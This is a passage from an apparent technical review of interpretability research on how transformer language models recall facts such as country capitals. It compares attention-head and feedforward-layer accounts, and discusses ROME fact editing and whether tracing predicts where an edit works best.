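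Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this check into a general method. For each head, they calculate a table of scores

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ contains the token embeddings, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ is the unembedding. The row for "France" shows which tokens the head would promote if it attended fully to the bare embedding of "France". The head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the second token is near the top of the first token's row. In most models, "near the top" means among the ten highest scores. If 60 of 100 capitals meet this standard, the head scores 0.6.

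Elhelo and Geva calculated these scores for 20 relations in six models without running the models. They then checked the scores against the heads' behaviour. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for countries and capitals had a correlation of 0.85 with what the heads promoted on actual text.

They also switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to a maximum of 150 in Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
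|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89%, 89% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

The heads for capitals are clearly necessary for naming capitals, and removing them does specific damage. But if they also carry the country's name to the last position, removing them would do just as much harm in a model whose feedforward layers look up the capital. Asking the same damaged model for the languages of those countries would help tell the two explanations apart. If it still named the languages, the country must have reached the last position by another route.

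The scores also leave out the query and key matrices, so they show what a head would output if it attended to France, but not what makes it attend to France when the question is about a capital. The model selects the relation through this attention step.

### A feedforward update that works for other countries

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, reached a conclusion closer to the routing claim. They gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium one solved example and then a question, such as "What is the capital of Poland?", and applied the unembedding readout at the last position. For this question, "Poland" was the top token from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it after the feedforward update in layer 19.

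Merullo and colleagues saved the update and inserted it into prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Without intervention, the model continues this pattern with "China". When they replaced the feedforward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with saved updates, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd and came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. A similar intervention put the capitalised form of a word first in 53.5 per cent of cases and the past tense of a verb first in 7.8 per cent. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalisation but less well for capitals and past tenses.

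The update came from a question about Poland, yet it promoted Beijing instead of Warsaw. It therefore carried something like "give the capital" and not a particular answer, much like the function vectors that other researchers had built from attention heads. A fixed vector can turn every country into its capital if the model arranges the words suitably. Suppose the first of two numbers identifies the nation and the second is 1 for a country and −1 for a capital:

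| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Poland | (1, 1) |
| Warsaw | (1, −1) |
| China | (−1, 1) |
| Beijing | (−1, −1) |

Adding (0, −2) turns the vector for Poland into the vector for Warsaw, and the vector for China into the vector for Beijing. The feedforward layer can add this same vector whichever country the question is about. The association between China and Beijing lies in how earlier layers and the unembedding matrix arrange the vectors. This association can't come from a later feedforward layer, since the intervention replaced all the feedforward outputs in the last six layers.

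This arrangement works only if each country has a different answer. Several countries share French as a language, but the same addition would give a different result for each country, so it could not produce French for all of them. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations.

They also removed feedforward layers, starting from the top of the network. In one test the model had to capitalise a colour word, and in the control it only had to copy the word from the prompt. Removing 24 of these layers from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, cut accuracy on capitalised answers to 1 per cent but reduced accuracy on copied ones by only 17 per cent. The late feedforward layers are therefore necessary for changing the word, though the result doesn't show whether they look up each answer or add the same vector each time.

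### Heads that pass on the country

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same relation without a solved example. Most of its detailed results come from running GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is".

They replaced the output of each head with its average over prompts about other countries and measured the direct effect on the final vector. Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 contributed most to the correct answer. Both attend mainly to the country and copy its name to the last position. The matrix of the layer 9 head also maps some countries to their capitals.

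The readout still favoured the country after layer 9 and after the attention part of layer 10, but the capital overtook it after layer 10's feedforward part. Lv and colleagues conclude that this feedforward layer applies the function.

When applied to the layer's output alone, however, the readout gave both the country and the capital a probability of about zero. To see how this can happen, suppose "France" scores 10 and "Paris" 9.8 before the layer, and an unrelated token scores 0. The layer adds −0.2 to "France", 0.3 to "Paris" and 5 to the unrelated token. The unrelated token scores highest in the output alone, but adding the output to the stream puts "Paris" ahead of "France", by 10.1 to 9.8.

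To find out what the layer contributes, the researchers approximated its output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant vector $b$. In the plane defined by the unembedding vectors of a country and its capital, $b$ closely matched the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. For the layer's whole output, the similarity was only 0.361.

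The value of 0.946 is less striking than it seems, because it corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, and a random direction in a plane would be that close to a given one about one time in ten. The result is more convincing if it holds over many pairs, and a similar analysis of GPT-2 large gave 0.821. In their main experiments, Lv and colleagues did not remove the feedforward layer to see whether the model still named the capital. If their account of $b$ is right, this layer pushes the stream from countries in general towards capitals in general, as the saved update did in GPT-2 Medium.

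### Why the accounts differ

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a further study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, makes the disagreement easier to analyse. They returned to GPT-2 Medium with the plain prompt "The capital of France is" and traced which components directly affect the final scores. Most were attention heads that attend to the country and promote the capital. Early and middle feedforward layers build up the vector at the country's position, as in the three-step account.

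| Study | Model | Typical prompt | Main method | Component that yields the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | "The Space Needle is in downtown" | Noise on the subject, then restoring | Feedforward layers at the subject |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | "Beats Music is owned by" | Blocking attention, reading single outputs | Attention heads |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | One solved example, then a question | Reading the stream, moving updates | Late feedforward layers |
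| Lv and colleagues | GPT-2 small | "As we all know, the capital of France is" | Patching heads, reading the stream, regression | Late feedforward layer, partly a head |
| *Circuit Component Reuse* | GPT-2 Medium | "The capital of France is" | Patching paths to the output | Attention heads |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies of GPT-2 Medium got different results. The solved example is an obvious difference between those studies, but Lv and colleagues found largely the same influential heads in GPT-2 small with zero, one or two examples.

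Differences in method probably explain more of the disagreement. Patching from prompts about other countries reveals only components whose output depends on the country. It misses a feedforward layer that adds the same push towards capitals for every country, because that layer's output is the same in both runs. Reading each layer's output separately can also miss such a layer, as happened in GPT-2 small, so the 31.3 per cent that Geva and colleagues measured for feedforward layers may be too low.

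Reading the accumulated stream has the opposite bias. It credits the layer where the answer overtakes the other candidates, even if attention heads supplied most of the answer's score. In Lv and colleagues' data, the stream just before the decisive feedforward layer had a cosine similarity of 0.213 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.197 with the capital's, so the capital was already close behind. Some of that similarity, however, may come from a component that all tokens share.

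The studies also used different relations. Merullo and colleagues concentrated on tasks with one answer per input, where a fixed vector can work. Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues used a set of facts that mixes many relations, including some in which many subjects share an answer.

These results are compatible with a division of labour in which feedforward layers at the subject retrieve facts, attention heads copy the country and often the capital to the final position, and late feedforward layers raise the scores of answers of the right kind. One could test the last part by patching the late feedforward output from `The capital of Japan is` into `The capital of France is`. The answer should move towards Tokyo if the layer looks up the capital, but remain Paris if it adds the same vector for both countries.

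### Facts that need no lookup table

For the identity and the swap, some nonlinear step had to combine the function with the symbol. A question about a capital may not require one, because few other questions have the same answer. The one-layer construction in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) has no feedforward layer. One head attends to the relation and promotes every attribute of that type, and another deals with the subject. If the second head promotes every attribute of the subject, the scores for the capital of France come out as follows:

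| | Paris | Berlin | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head, for "capital" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject head, for "France" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Simple addition gives the right answer, but it fails for places of birth and death if one person was born in Vienna and died in London, and another was born in London and died in Vienna. Both cities are then associated with both people and both relations, and the four facts have the same pattern as the swap.

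Either attention or a feedforward network can handle such cases. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives one construction in which attention is uniform and a feedforward network selects the relation, and another with no feedforward network. In the second, each relation has its own head, which attends to the subject only when the prompt contains that relation.

Results on trained models suggest that the division of work varies with the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how much single heads specialise in it. It also cites earlier work that found relation-specific neurons mostly in feedforward layers, and describes factual recall as several mechanisms whose effects add together.

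Model families also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than feedforward layers do. The study blocked each layer's output directly because Meng and colleagues' severing test did not suppress attention enough. Early attention may matter partly because many names have several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues describe work in which early heads join the parts of an athlete's name at its last token, and feedforward layers then derive the athlete's sport.

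This research has not produced a consensus. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists storage in feedforward layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents the older account as an idealised case, in which a feedforward layer at "Jordan" retrieves facts about Michael Jordan and an attention head carries them to the last position.

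### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one feedforward layer. It treats this matrix as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. The key $k_*$ is the activation that the subject produces inside the layer, and the value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give a new answer. The edit is

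$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises how keys vary in ordinary text and serves to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, a fact with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value. The key identifies only the subject, so the value has to contain the relation together with its answer, such as "is in Paris" for the Space Needle.

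On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually make such edits. The measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

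$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new})}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. If editing works best where a fact is stored, layers with a large tracing effect should have high scores. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was instead slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. Regression gave the following shares of explained variance:

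| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held with other editing methods, whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on five problems, including erasing a fact, strengthening it and forcing the model to recall it when noise was added to the subject. Tracing never explained more than 3.2 percentage points of variance beyond what the choice of layer explained.

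They suggest that an edit can override information that other layers have accumulated. If five layers each add 0.2 to the score of "Seattle", an edit at any layer that adds 3 to the score of "Paris" will outweigh them. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Elhelo and Geva's scores fit this idea, since they found relations spread over many heads to varying degrees.

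A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a function is located in a particular layer. Tracing shows which vectors carry information about a fact, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Neither method directly measures which weights produce the answer on ordinary prompts, which is what the routing claim is about. ROME's success is especially weak evidence on this point because the method searches for whatever feedforward output will make the model give the new answer.

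Similarly, when researchers insert a vector that makes a model perform a task, the layer where the insertion works best may not be the layer where the model normally prepares or uses such a vector.

Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is useless. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at other tokens. Tracing predicted the best position for an edit better than it predicted the best layer, although this comparison uses averages and does not test individual facts.
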